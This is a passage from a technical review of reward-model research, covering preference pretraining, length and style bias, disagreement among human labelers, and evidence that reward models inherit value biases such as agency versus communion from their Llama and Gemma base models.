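In a ranked pair, the model compares two answers to the same question. In the binary pairs from 2021, it compares two copies of one answer, one labelled GOOD and the other BAD. Askell and colleagues found that pretraining on binary pairs rather than ranked pairs raised average accuracy after fine-tuning by about 5 percentage points with 500 fine-tuning pairs and 2 points with 5,000, though results varied widely between tasks.

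Some of the researchers were surprised that binary pretraining worked better than ranked pretraining, because a reward model has to rank texts and ranked pairs seem the natural preparation. They suggested in hindsight that ranked pretraining gives every kind of text a place on a scale. If labelers on the next task order texts differently, fine-tuning must "unscramble" that scale before it can build the right one. Binary pretraining fixes less of the order, so there is less to undo.

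They tested this idea on artificial data in which they controlled how far two rankings differed:

1. They took the 676 ordered pairs of capital letters, from AA to ZZ, as symbols and put them in a random order. This was the target ranking. A "text" was one symbol repeated several times, and the better text in a pair was the one whose symbol came earlier.
2. They made four scrambled rankings by swapping randomly chosen symbols in the target ranking 10, 40, 160 or 640 times.
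3. They made a binary set in which every symbol in the first half of the target ranking was good and every symbol in the second half was bad.
4. They pretrained one model on each of these five sets, fine-tuned all of them on the target ranking, and compared them with a model that had skipped pretraining.

The more scrambled the pretraining ranking was, the more fine-tuning pairs the model needed. Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, the model did worse with pretraining than without it. The binary set helped about as much as the ranking with 40 swaps, which left roughly nine in ten symbols in their original places.

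The experiment shows convincingly that learning the wrong ranking hurts performance on the later task. It does not show that binary labels reduce this harm, because the researchers took those labels from the target ranking, so every GOOD and BAD label was correct for the later task. Labels based on forum votes may be wrong, since labelers may reject an answer that voters liked. A fairer test would derive binary labels from the heavily scrambled rankings and check whether they do less harm than those rankings.

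The advantage on real text has other possible causes. Relabelling doubles the number of pairs, so one pass over the binary set updates the weights twice as many times. Relabelling also adds the less popular answers to the text the model learns to predict. Four of the seven fine-tuning tasks have nearly the same format as the binary pairs, with the model scoring one statement under two opposite verdicts. Practice with that format may have helped regardless of how voters rank answers.

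If the unscrambling explanation is right, it is evidence against a single general notion of preference. A nearly correct ranking was better preparation than binary labels in the experiment with symbols, but worse with real votes. Forum voters' order would then have to differ substantially from the order that the later tasks required.

### A discrepancy in WorldPM's recipe

Wang and colleagues cite the 2021 result and say they kept to the binary approach, but their method seems to use what Askell and colleagues would have called ranked pairs. They describe sampling two answers to a question and training the model to give a higher score to the one with more net votes. One of their examples, about freelance web development, pairs an answer with 11 upvotes and an answer with 8, and neither has a GOOD or BAD label.

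The most likely explanation is a difference in terminology. The WorldPM paper defines its preference label as 0 or 1, depending on which of the two answers people preferred, and "binary" may refer to that. Alternatively, the team may have relabelled the pairs without reporting it.

WorldPM also used the Bradley-Terry loss alone, without the language-modelling loss that the 2021 models needed to keep their gains. So it seems to have used both of the options that Askell and colleagues rejected, and it still improved most results after fine-tuning.

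Scale may account for this. WorldPM had nearly twice as many pairs, much larger updates and base models with far more language-model pretraining. The later tasks also differed, since comparisons of assistants' responses may resemble Stack Exchange's ranking more closely than moral verdicts do. Without a controlled comparison, it is unclear which difference mattered. Four runs on the same votes, with the same number of updates, would settle it if they used ranked or binary pairs, each with and without the language-modelling loss. Until then, WorldPM's gains are weak evidence on whether the 2021 recipe works at larger scale.

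### How reliance on length declines

Askell and colleagues suspected that a model trained on the preference loss alone would learn trivial features such as length. Wang and colleagues tested this on held-out Stack Exchange pairs, split by whether voters had preferred the longer or the shorter answer.

Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs where the longer answer won, but on only 57% of those where the shorter answer won. Accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly level, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. A model that used only length would score 100% and 0%, so this one was using other information even at the start, though it relied too heavily on length.

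The researchers also calculated the phi coefficient, which measures the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Here it is close to 0 if the model picks the longer answer half the time and 1 if it always does. Voters somewhat favoured longer answers, perhaps because people who write more have usually made more effort. The models favoured them more strongly, but the gap tended to shrink as the models and the data grew. Formatting marks, such as headings and bold type, had less influence than length.

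Wang and colleagues suggest that a model first fits the majority of pairs, in which the longer answer wins. The remaining pairs contradict that rule, so the model can lower its loss further only by finding features that explain both groups. This supports the shared-features claim and may explain why WorldPM did not need a language-modelling loss. But the training and held-out pairs both came from Stack Exchange, so the model was learning what that forum's voters valued besides length, and other people may value different things.

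### Flat results on subjective tests

Training on more Stack Exchange votes did not help WorldPM predict the preferences in its three subjective test sets. These sets contain the choices of Chatbot Arena visitors, HelpSteer2's trained annotators, and, in the helpfulness part of RMB, GPT-4. At every model size, the loss on these sets soon levelled off or began to rise. Accuracy on Arena votes was 62.8% after 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs and 63.1% after two million, while RewardBench accuracy rose from 84.4% to 85.9%.

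Wang and colleagues mainly blame the tests. On their account, the model was becoming less biased towards long, heavily formatted responses, while the people and AI systems behind the labels were not. To examine this, they used the same style correction as in their fine-tuning tests, which replaces the model's score difference D with a corrected difference:

R = αD + βZ

Z measures how the two responses differ in length and in their numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. The length term starts as the difference in length divided by the total length, so responses of 300 and 100 tokens give 0.5. α and β are fitted to the test labels, so if labelers reward length and the model does not, β corrects for this.

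As their account predicts, the correction lowered the loss on the Arena and GPT-4 sets, and the reduction grew with training. They also had WorldPM models choose among 256 responses to each prompt in two chat benchmarks. With more training, the chosen responses became shorter. Scores on Arena Hard kept improving until about 10 million pairs, but the largest model's best result on AlpacaEval came at 600,000. Arena Hard's AI judge is instructed to look for concise answers, while AlpacaEval's is instructed only to pick the output that is best from a human perspective, so the same change in the reward model counted as an improvement on Arena Hard and a decline on AlpacaEval.

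Some labels are wrong. In one Arena example, a visitor preferred a false proof that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The rejected response gave a correct counterexample (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13), and WorldPM scored it higher. The paper gives a second case involving a faulty browser script. The researchers selected both cases, so we can't tell from them how common such mistakes are.

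Bias towards style cannot be the whole explanation. The loss on HelpSteer2 did not fall with more data either, even though its annotators followed guidelines, several of them judged each response, and the style correction barely changed the results on their labels. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction does not explain the lack of improvement, and suspect some further conflict between forum voters' preferences and those in the tests.

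Overconfidence is another possible explanation for the flat loss, but a weak one. If labelers split evenly on a pair, a model that scores both responses equally has a loss of 0.69, while one that scores them 2 apart has an average loss of 1.13. A model could therefore improve on clear cases and still show a flat loss because its scores on divided pairs had moved too far apart. But fitting α rescales all the scores to suit the test, which removes any general overconfidence, and the curves still did not improve with more data.

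The models also had not reached the highest accuracy possible on the Arena labels. A Qwen model of the same size reached 65.5% after fine-tuning on the 800,000 pairs from RLHFlow, without any forum votes, and the 72-billion-parameter model reached 67.6%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached only 60.9% after fine-tuning on a smaller set labelled by GPT-4, so not every alternative to forum votes does better. But the Arena votes clearly contain a learnable pattern that the models did not learn from Stack Exchange.

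### What a single score does when people disagree

The other explanation is that Stack Exchange's voters, Arena's visitors and HelpSteer2's annotators want different things, and that individuals within each group do too. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 articles on human feedback in language models and concluded that current methods often rest on unsatisfactory assumptions that preferences are stable, universal and objective. Many of the articles aimed for "high-quality" text with little discussion of whether people agree on what that is. Some older machine-translation projects acknowledged that human feedback was noisy but still tried to extract one preference from it.

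A single score can work even when judgments disagree. Bai and colleagues' judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, yet one reward model could learn both, and larger models were less sensitive to the ratio of the two in the training data. A request for help with a robbery calls for a different response from a request for help with an essay, so the prompt usually shows which standard applies, but it doesn't show whether a person prefers short answers.

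*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as information that affects people's choices but is missing from the training data. It proves that ordinary preference learning combines choices across hidden contexts using the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average.

This rule can overturn a majority. Suppose a prompt has a brief, a medium and a long answer. Of the people asked, 55% prefer brief to medium and medium to long. The other 45% find the brief answer useless, so they prefer medium to long and long to brief. With equally many labels on each pair, the answers win these shares of their comparisons:

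| Answer | Against brief | Against medium | Against long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Medium | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Long | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The medium answer gets the highest score. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores give it about a 63% chance of being chosen over the brief one, but only 45% of people would choose it. More labels from the same people would not correct the error, because no single set of scores can reproduce all three results. The medium answer may well be a good compromise, but its high score does not reflect a preference that everyone shares.

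Bai and colleagues noticed a related problem. If response A scores 2 points above B, and B scores 2 points above C, the formula gives A an 88% chance of being chosen over B, and B the same chance over C. It must then give A a 98% chance over C. They expect the true figure to be lower, because a single scale may not capture preferences.

Wang and colleagues trained models on only the forum pairs whose votes contradicted Qwen's reward model. Accuracy fell below chance, to about 38% on Arena votes and 20% or less on RewardBench. Reversing these models' answers would have made them nearly as accurate as models trained on the pairs that the filter kept. The researchers concluded that the contradictory votes express genuine but opposite preferences, and that a model should learn what the two groups have in common.

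That conclusion doesn't follow, because the experiment would have produced much the same result whether the votes reflected considered preferences or random errors. Even if every vote had been a coin flip, the filter would have kept only the votes that contradicted Qwen's model, and training on them would have taught the reverse of that model's judgments. Since Qwen's model does well on the benchmarks, a model that reversed its judgments would do badly.

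So far, differences in what groups prefer explain the flat results at least as well as faulty tests do. They fit the gaps between websites, the lack of progress on carefully made labels, and the fact that models trained on other comparisons predict Arena votes better. But most of these facts could also be explained by differences in the kind of text being judged. Stack Exchange users voted on text written by people, and they might judge chatbot responses much as Arena visitors do.

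### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could show the same few thousand pairs of chatbot responses to Stack Exchange users and to Arena visitors. Each pair would need perhaps twenty labels from each group, and some people would judge the same pair again weeks later. Researchers would then compare WorldPM models saved at different points in training with the share of each group that chose each response. Each explanation, if it were the main one, predicts a different combination of results:

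| Main cause of the flat results | Repeat judgments by one person | Loss on Stack Exchange users' labels | Loss on Arena visitors' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless labels | often change | falls with more votes | falls with more votes |
| Individuals differ, but the groups agree on average | rarely change | falls with more votes | falls with more votes |
| The two groups differ | rarely change | falls with more votes | stays flat |
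| Votes on human text do not carry over to chatbot text | may or may not change | stays flat | stays flat |

Researchers would have to choose pairs of similar length and formatting, or a shared preference for long responses could hide progress in both groups. They could also train a second model on labels that identify who made them. If it predicted new choices by those people much better than a single score did, the remaining disagreement would reflect stable personal preferences, and more forum votes would not remove it.

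## How a base model's values appear in its reward model

Comparison pairs leave many of a reward model's scores undetermined, and the base model influences those scores. A group based mainly at Oxford found that reward models built on Meta's Llama and those built on Google's Gemma score different values highly, at least in one-word answers.

### Why a bias can survive fine-tuning

A reward model computes a score from the hidden state h of a response, using the weights w of its output layer. Suppose for simplicity that training changes only w. A comparison in which the labeler preferred A to B then changes w by

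Δw = η (1 − P) (h_A − h_B)

where η is the learning rate and P is the probability that the model already gave to the labeler's choice. The same update changes the score of every other response C by

Δr(C) = η (1 − P) (h_A − h_B) · h_C

The product with h_C is positive if the base model represents C as more like A than B, negative if it represents C as more like B, and zero if C is unrelated to the difference between A and B. A million comparisons of Python functions might therefore barely change how the reward model ranks "freedom" and "love" as answers to a question about life. They might also change the ranking by accident, if the base model represents one of the words as slightly more like good code.

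This calculation ignores that full training also changes the weights that produce the hidden states. But Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, use a separate mathematical analysis to reach the similar conclusion that what a reward model learns from one response carries over to others mainly through their hidden states. In experiments with six base models of one to eight billion parameters, reward models that scored responses from hidden states usually performed better on paraphrased and translated responses than those that computed the reward from token probabilities.

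### Scoring the whole vocabulary

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied what reward models had absorbed, using a method they call exhaustive token search. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma 2. The search is slow because a reward model needs a separate pass through the network for each answer, but it is certain to find the best and worst one-token answers, and researchers don't have to guess beforehand which words to test.

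The researchers searched ten open reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3 models, that did well on the original RewardBench. They compared ranks instead of raw scores because one model's scores averaged −30.4 and another's 16.6.

The clearest contrast was between two small models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model ranked variants of "love" at the top, along with "wonder", "hope" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own). The Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first and also placed "opportunity", "discovery" and "experience" high. At the bottom, the Gemma-based model ranked mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model ranked mostly fragments of computer code.

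The difference is smaller than this pair suggests. "Love" was the top answer for all four Gemma-based models and for four of the six Llama-based ones. Of the other two Llama-based models, one had "life" as its top answer and the other had "freedom".

### How much the base model explains

The researchers compared all 45 pairs of the ten reward models using Kendall's τ, which measures how far two rankings agree. It is the probability that both models put two randomly chosen tokens in the same order, minus the probability that they put them in opposite orders. Pairs with the same base model tended to agree more. In the team's follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) reported that the choice of base model on its own accounted for about 27% of the variance in token-rank differences.

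That figure probably overstates the base model's own contribution, because the developer, the number of parameters and the RewardBench ranking also predicted which models agreed. When Christian, Kirk and colleagues put all four factors into one regression, the benchmark ranking accounted for nearly all the explained variance, and the base model was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). In the best-fitting combination, the coefficient was 0.69 for ranking and 0.05 for base model.

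The sample makes these factors hard to separate. Of the ten models, three Gemma-based models with 27 billion parameters ranked highest on RewardBench, the six Llama-based models came next, and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model came last. Reward models with the same base therefore usually ranked close together, and might agree simply because they were about equally good. The researchers concluded that reward models appear to inherit idiosyncratic biases from their base models, but the regression supports this only weakly. The later study has better evidence because it tested a specific difference in values.

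### Agency and communion in ten reward models

Psychologists often describe human values along two dimensions. Agency covers individual goals and ability, such as freedom and success, and communion covers relationships with others, such as love and friendship. A dictionary published in 2019 lists words for each and has been validated for measuring both in ordinary text. Many of its entries are stems, such as "win*". Christian and colleagues wrote out the plausible completions by hand, because automatic completion would have included "winter".

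The researchers then tested the same ten reward models on 54 questions. Half asked about the best thing, combining three adjectives ("greatest", "best" and "most good"), three scopes ("ever", "of all time" and "in the world") and three ways of asking for a single word. The other 27 were matching questions about the worst thing. Each model ranked 263 agency and communion words as answers to each question, and the researchers took the median rank in each category. (Their appendix counts only 162 nouns for this analysis, and they do not explain the discrepancy.) They did the same with 2,040 words from a second dictionary, which sorts moral language into five "foundations".

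The table shows which family's reward models ranked each kind of word higher:

| Words about | As the best thing | As the worst thing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama | Gemma |
| Communion | Gemma | Llama |
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Fairness | Llama | no clear difference |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |

The reversal for agency and communion matters because some words score well whatever the question. In the 2025 data, "sonder" and evasive answers such as "depends" ranked highly as both the best and the worst thing ever. Gemma-based models, however, ranked communion words lower than Llama-based models did as the worst thing. This is what one would expect if the scores reflect how good the thing is, since a general tendency to score communion words highly would have made Gemma-based models rank them higher on that question too.

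Care is the only moral foundation for which the difference between models reverses when the question changes from the best thing to the worst. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based models did in both cases, which suggests that they generally score those words higher, not that they value authority more. Gemma-based models showed the same pattern for loyalty and sanctity. Christian and colleagues focused the rest of their study on agency and communion because that result was the clearest, so their later findings do not show that base models pass on every kind of value.

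The two families differed moderately in how they ranked agency and communion, with a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation) between 0.40 and 0.43. If the ranks followed bell curves, a random result from the family that ranked a category higher on average would have a higher rank than one from the other family about 61% of the time.

A count of the ten highest-scoring tokens, restricted to tokens that both families share, shows what this means in practice:

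| Reward models | Communion tokens in the top ten | Agency tokens in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-based | 5 | 0 |
| Llama-based | 3.67 | 2.33 |

Even in the Llama-based models, communion tokens outnumbered agency tokens and ranked higher on average (3.75, against 6.67 for agency). The Llama-based models therefore prefer agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones. Christian and colleagues reasonably expect the top tokens to influence an assistant most, but they did not train any assistants against these reward models to check.

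The survey also cannot fully separate the effect of the base model from the effect of size, because three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while the Llama-based ones have three or eight billion. The ten models come from only five developers, so they are not independent tests. Both problems make it more important to look at the base models directly.

### The same pattern before reward training

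If the reward models inherited the difference, Llama and Gemma should show it before any training on comparisons. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 (two billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (three billion) gave to 82 agency and communion nouns, each a single token in both vocabularies. The two models are close enough in size that size is unlikely to explain a difference between them.

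Llama again ranked agency nouns higher as the best thing, Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and both differences reversed for the worst thing. The researchers then repeated the test with the pretrained versions and found the same pattern. The difference therefore goes back to pretraining, though the experiment does not show which texts or training choices caused it.

The statistical test treats each question as a separate observation, so its very small p-values mean that the result holds when the questions are reworded. The test covers only two language models, so the p-values don't show that the result holds for language models in general.

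In the 2025 study, later training removed some pretrained preferences but left the difference between agency and communion in place. "God", "pizza" and "chocolate" were among the most likely answers to the "greatest thing" question for pretrained Gemma models, but not for the instruction-tuned ones, and the reward models did not rank them at the top either.

It is less clear how the base model's probabilities influence the reward model's scores. The reward model's new output layer starts with random weights, so the link between probability and score has to form during training on comparisons. The output layer may learn to give higher scores to answers that the base model rates as probable, because good responses in the comparison data are usually probable too. Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models would then favour different words because their base models assign those words different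 probabilities.

The 2025 study offers some indirect support for this, because words that are common in English tended to score higher. For the "greatest thing" question, the effect was significant in eight of the ten reward models. After Christian, Kirk and colleagues adjusted for positive words being more common, that number fell to five, but for the "worst thing" question it rose from seven to eight. They suspect that the base model's knowledge of word frequency carries over into the scores. Nobody has shown that values carry over in the same way, and the 2026 paper leaves the mechanism to future work.

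### Turning the difference between two models into a reward

Comparing probabilities for a prepared list of words can miss differences in words outside the list, so Christian and colleagues wanted a score for every token that would describe how Llama differs from Gemma. They used the same formula as POLAR's developers, which follows from the goal of RLHF and gives the reward that would turn one language model into another.

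For one prompt x, reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β looks for the model π that maximises

Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y | x) log[ π(y | x) / π₁(y | x) ]

where π₁ is the starting model and each sum runs over all responses y. The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. Call the best model π₂. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the total, so the net benefit of extra probability must be equal for all responses:

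r(x, y) − β log[ π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x) ] = c(x)

The constant c(x) depends on the prompt but not on the response. Rearranging gives the implicit reward:

r(x, y) = β log[ π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x) ] + c(x)

The formula applies to any two language models that give every answer a nonzero probability, whether or not one was trained from the other. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Since c(x) is the same for every answer to a question, the logarithm alone determines their ranking.

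In practice, this ranking is full of junk. Suppose Gemma gives a stray piece of code a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and Llama gives it 10⁻¹², so neither model would ever write it. The natural logarithm of the ratio is 18.4, while a real answer whose probability rises from 0.10 to 0.60 gets only 1.79. The code would look ten times as important as the real answer.

The researchers' remedy was to multiply the difference in log probabilities by the average of the two probabilities. With p as the first model's probability and q as the second's:

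score = 0.5 (p + q) (log q − log p)

The real answer scores 0.35 × 1.79, or about 0.63, while the stray code scores about 0.000000000009. Swapping the two models changes the sign of a score but not its size, so a single ranking shows what each model favours more than the other does.

### Testing the score on an altered Gemma

To check that the score detects real changes, Christian and colleagues deliberately altered the two-billion-parameter Gemma. They fine-tuned it for 50 passes over 360 examples to answer with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". The altered model then gave one of these words in answer to all nine questions held back from training.

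The researchers compared the altered model with the original using eight candidate measures. When the prompts had the same format as in training, four measures, including the mixture-weighted score, put all ten words in their top ten. In a different format, the mixture-weighted score performed as well as one that weights only by the altered model's probability, and the researchers preferred the mixture-weighted score for its symmetry. In the main text, they make the stronger claim that it outperformed every alternative. Of the lists in the moral dictionary, only the authority words received non-zero mixture-weighted scores.

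The test was easy because fifty passes over the same ten words change a model far more crudely than a difference in pretraining would. The experiment shows that the score can detect words whose probabilities have changed. It does not show that those words represent values the model applies in longer answers.

### Freedom and love across 21 pairs

The researchers then compared Llama with Gemma on the "greatest thing" question, using a method that was given no information about agency or communion. The scores compare the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with each size of Gemma 2, all instruction-tuned. Positive scores mean Llama favours the word.

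| Gemma's parameters | "Freedom" | "Love" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.50 | −0.39 |
| 9 billion | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| 27 billion | 1.29 | −0.64 |

"Freedom" ranked first among 85,517 tokens in all three comparisons. "Love" ranked last in two and second to last in the third, where only a pair of asterisks, used for bold type, ranked lower. Christian and colleagues reasonably suggest that agency versus communion may be one of the largest differences between the two models. Because the method wasn't designed to look for this difference, the finding is stronger evidence than another result from a prepared list would be.

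When the comparison was extended to all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 with Llama 3 models of one to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" every time. "Love" was always among the bottom two tokens, and "Freedom" was among the highest in 17 pairings. The 21 results come from only seven Llama and three Gemma models answering one question, but they do show that the original pair's result wasn't a fluke.

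The gap between the two words usually widened with model size. The researchers take this as a sign that the effect grows, but that is doubtful. The same Llama model appears in every row of the table, so the score for "Freedom" must be rising because larger Gemma models give the word less probability. If Llama gives it 20%, for example, and Gemma's probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the score rises from 0.53 to 1.22, but no user would notice the change. Larger models may simply give more probability to their most likely answer.

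The scores also confirm that Llama often answers "Love". The largest Gemma model seems to have put nearly all its probability on "Love", because every other token it favoured more than Llama did has a score very close to zero. If so, the word's score of −0.64 implies that Llama gave it a probability of about 40%.

### What one-word answers leave out

Some of the tokens that Llama favoured are word fragments. In the comparison with the smallest Gemma model, the top ten included "Un", "Cur" and "Har", along with "Friend". "Har" and "Friend" look like the beginnings of "Harmony" and "Friendship", which are communion words and would count against the general pattern. They may have appeared only because the two tokenizers split words differently. The survey of ten reward models largely avoids this problem, since a reward model can score a word of any number of tokens. The implicit reward cannot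 do this, and Razin and colleagues found that rewards of this kind depend heavily on the exact tokens in a response, so training can raise the reward for one response and lower it for another that means the same.

It is also unclear whether a ranking of words predicts how a reward model scores whole answers. Christian and colleagues cite the 2025 study's searches for longer responses as preliminary evidence that it does. In these searches, an algorithm started from a string of filler tokens and repeatedly swapped tokens to raise the score. For a Gemma-based model, one of the highest-scoring long answers to a question about the best thing ever was a jumble of words that included "authentic Love". That fits the one-word result, but the reported short searches used only this model, so they cannot show whether the difference from Llama persists in longer answers. Christian, Kirk and colleagues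 describe the searches as a proof of concept, and the highest-scoring strings are too ungrammatical for an assistant to produce.

Their comparison with human opinion is more informative about short phrases. The website EloEverything had collected 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts from about 12,500 volunteers. The researchers had the reward models rank the same 7,530 items. Whatever their base model, the reward models agreed more with one another (average τ of 0.55) than with the volunteers (0.29). Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, at least three of them built on Llama. The volunteers ranked "Universe" first, while the models placed it 320th on average. Some of the disagreement was inevitable, because the volunteers were not a representative sample and saw a picture with each item.

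Evidence from full responses indicates that the base model matters, but this evidence concerns style. Malik and colleagues found in their work on RewardBench 2 that reward models ranked responses from their own base model's lineage slightly higher on average. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models and found that they systematically rewarded or penalised responses that resembled the writing of particular language models. Three of the five shared Skywork's training procedure but had different base models. A preference for a familiar style could come from the same source as a preference for familiar words. However, these findings are not evidence that a Llama-based reward model would favour advice to take a job abroad over equally good advice to stay near one's family, the kind of case where a preference for agency or communion would matter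 to a user.

Testing such cases would need more than one measure. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, a 2026 paper that turned existing tests of social values into comparison pairs, found that different diagnostics for the same bias disagreed. Opposite biases in different categories also cancelled out in the overall scores. A median rank over a long list of words could hide differences in the same way, for example if a model ranked family words high and friendship words low.

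The evidence also covers few model families. An exploratory test with a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model produced a reward model that favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, so the difference is not limited to one pair of companies. No other group appears to have repeated the survey of reward models. The closest independent support that Christian and colleagues cite is a 2026 study by Murthy and others, which tracked trade-offs between values in language models during RLHF. In that study, the choice of base model also had a lasting effect, and the gaps were largest at the start of training.

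## Whether preference training removes inherited biases

Ordinary training on comparisons can largely erase a bias inherited from the base model, but it does not always do so. The survey of public reward models could not test this because their developers used different data and settings, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical comparisons. After about 77,000 pairs the two models still ranked agency and communion words differently, but after about 106,000 the difference had largely gone. However, a Qwen-based model kept its bias with the same amount of data, and two publicly released models kept theirs after more than 630,000 pairs.

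### The gap during training

The base models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 (three billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (two billion). Each run made two passes over its data with the standard Bradley-Terry loss and 16 pairs per update. The researchers saved a copy of the model every 1,000 updates, ran an exhaustive token search on each copy with the "greatest thing ever" question, and compared the ranks of the agency and communion words that both vocabularies contain.

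The run on the Skywork preference set lasted 9,578 updates. The gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed through the fourth, but did not close after that. Over the run, the Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors", "teachers" and "volunteers" lower. The Llama-based model came to score "compromises", "marriages" and "families" higher and "accuracy" and "decision" lower.

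At 16 pairs per update, the first pass ended near update 4,800, so the second half of the run only repeated pairs that the models had already seen. More comparisons might therefore have helped, despite the flat stretch. But repetition can't fully explain the flat stretch, because the ranks of agency and communion words settled about a third of the way through training, after roughly 50,000 pairs. Other parts of the ranking were still changing at that point. Kendall's τ between the Llama-based model's ranking at update 4,000 and its final ranking was about 0.75, meaning that about one pair of tokens in eight ended up in the opposite order. For the Gemma-based model, τ was about 0.85.

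The pattern is less clear in the highest-scoring tokens than in the median ranks. The five highest-scoring tokens in the finished Llama-based model included "LOVE", "LIFE", ".SUCCESS" and "groot", while the Gemma-based model's included "Wonder" and "Possibility". It would be hard to tell from these tokens alone which model leaned towards communion.

### The effect of more data

The second collection, Unified Feedback, has about 850,000 comparisons and does not overlap with the Skywork set. Christian and colleagues trained on subsets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs. The table puts these runs beside the others in the study:

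| Base models compared | Comparison data | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | Unified Feedback, 13,000 to 53,000 pairs | open |
| Llama and Gemma | Skywork, 77,000 pairs | narrower than at the start, but open |
| Llama and Gemma | Unified Feedback, 106,000 pairs | largely closed |
| Qwen and Llama | Unified Feedback, up to 106,000 pairs | open |
| Llama and Gemma, with regularisation | other public sets, over 630,000 pairs, then Skywork | large |

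The source of the comparisons made little difference, although only one result comes from the Skywork set and four come from Unified Feedback. The number of comparisons mattered more, and Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 pairs or more.

They nevertheless conclude that pretraining creates value biases that "cannot be readily overcome via preference modeling". Their own ablation contradicts this for Llama and Gemma. Its largest subset had 106,000 pairs, which is small beside the 26 million that Skywork's second project kept after curation. Collecting 106,000 pairs from scratch would cost between $11,000 and $74,000 at the prices Liu and colleagues estimate for human annotation. The subset was also only an eighth of Unified Feedback, so the researchers already had the data for a much stronger test. The results better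 support the narrower conclusion that a developer who fine-tunes on a few tens of thousands of pairs, about the size of HelpSteer3-Preference, should expect some of the base model's values to remain.

Even the figure of 100,000 is rough. The researchers fixed the random seed, which sets the output layer's starting weights and the order of the data, and did not report how results vary between seeds. The training curves also come from a single question. A run with a different seed might have closed the gap at 53,000 pairs or left it open at 106,000.

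A closed gap between two reward models shows only that their rankings now agree. The models may have learned the values of the people who labeled the data, or they may have picked up the same bias from it. Distinguishing these possibilities would require comparing the models' rankings with the labelers' own rankings of the same words.

### Two cases in which the gap stayed open

The exploratory runs with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct suggest the opposite of the main result. During training on the Skywork set, the Qwen-based model's preference for communion did not weaken and, if anything, grew. On Unified Feedback, its gap with the Llama-based model remained after training on 106,000 pairs. Christian and colleagues report in their main text that its gap with the Gemma-based model also remained, but their appendix mentions only Llama.

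So the amount of data needed depends on the base model, and nobody knows how much Qwen needs. One of the finished Qwen-based model's five highest-scoring answers for the greatest thing ever was also a fragment of "merchantability", a word that appears mostly in software licences. The model may therefore be scoring isolated words partly by accident, which could make its median ranks for agency and communion less meaningful than those of the other two models.

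The other exception is a pair of released reward models, one built on the same three-billion-parameter Llama and the other on the same small Gemma. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduced their training method. The models keep the base model's next-token output layer alongside the new scoring layer, and their loss includes a regulariser that preserves the hidden states' ability to generate text. The developers first trained them this way on about 632,000 pairs from public datasets, then trained them on the Skywork set without the regulariser.

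The regulariser could preserve a bias because both output layers depend on the same hidden states. For Llama to keep answering "Freedom", training must leave the states that lead to this answer largely intact, so the scoring layer can still use them. Plain Bradley-Terry training has no such constraint and can change the states in any way that lowers the loss. The regulariser is meant to help a reward model judge unfamiliar responses by keeping what the base model learned in pretraining. If that includes the base model's values, keeping it would both improve generalisation and make the bias more persistent.

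Christian and colleagues call this explanation conceivable and ask for more targeted experiments. The released models differ from the ones they trained in their data, their regulariser and the addition of an extra stage. Training on the same 632,000 pairs with and without the regulariser would separate its effect from those of the other two differences. If the unregularised models also kept the gap, the estimate of 100,000 pairs would apply only to Unified Feedback.

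### What the experiment could not separate

Every run started from an instruction-tuned model. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma show the same difference in their word probabilities, so instruction tuning did not create that difference, but it may have strengthened or weakened it before the experiment began. Starting from pretrained models would be practical. When Malik and colleagues started from the pretrained eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, their reward model scored 64.9 on RewardBench 2, against 72.8 when they started from the instruction-tuned version. They measured only accuracy, so their results do not show which starting point passes on more of the base model's values.

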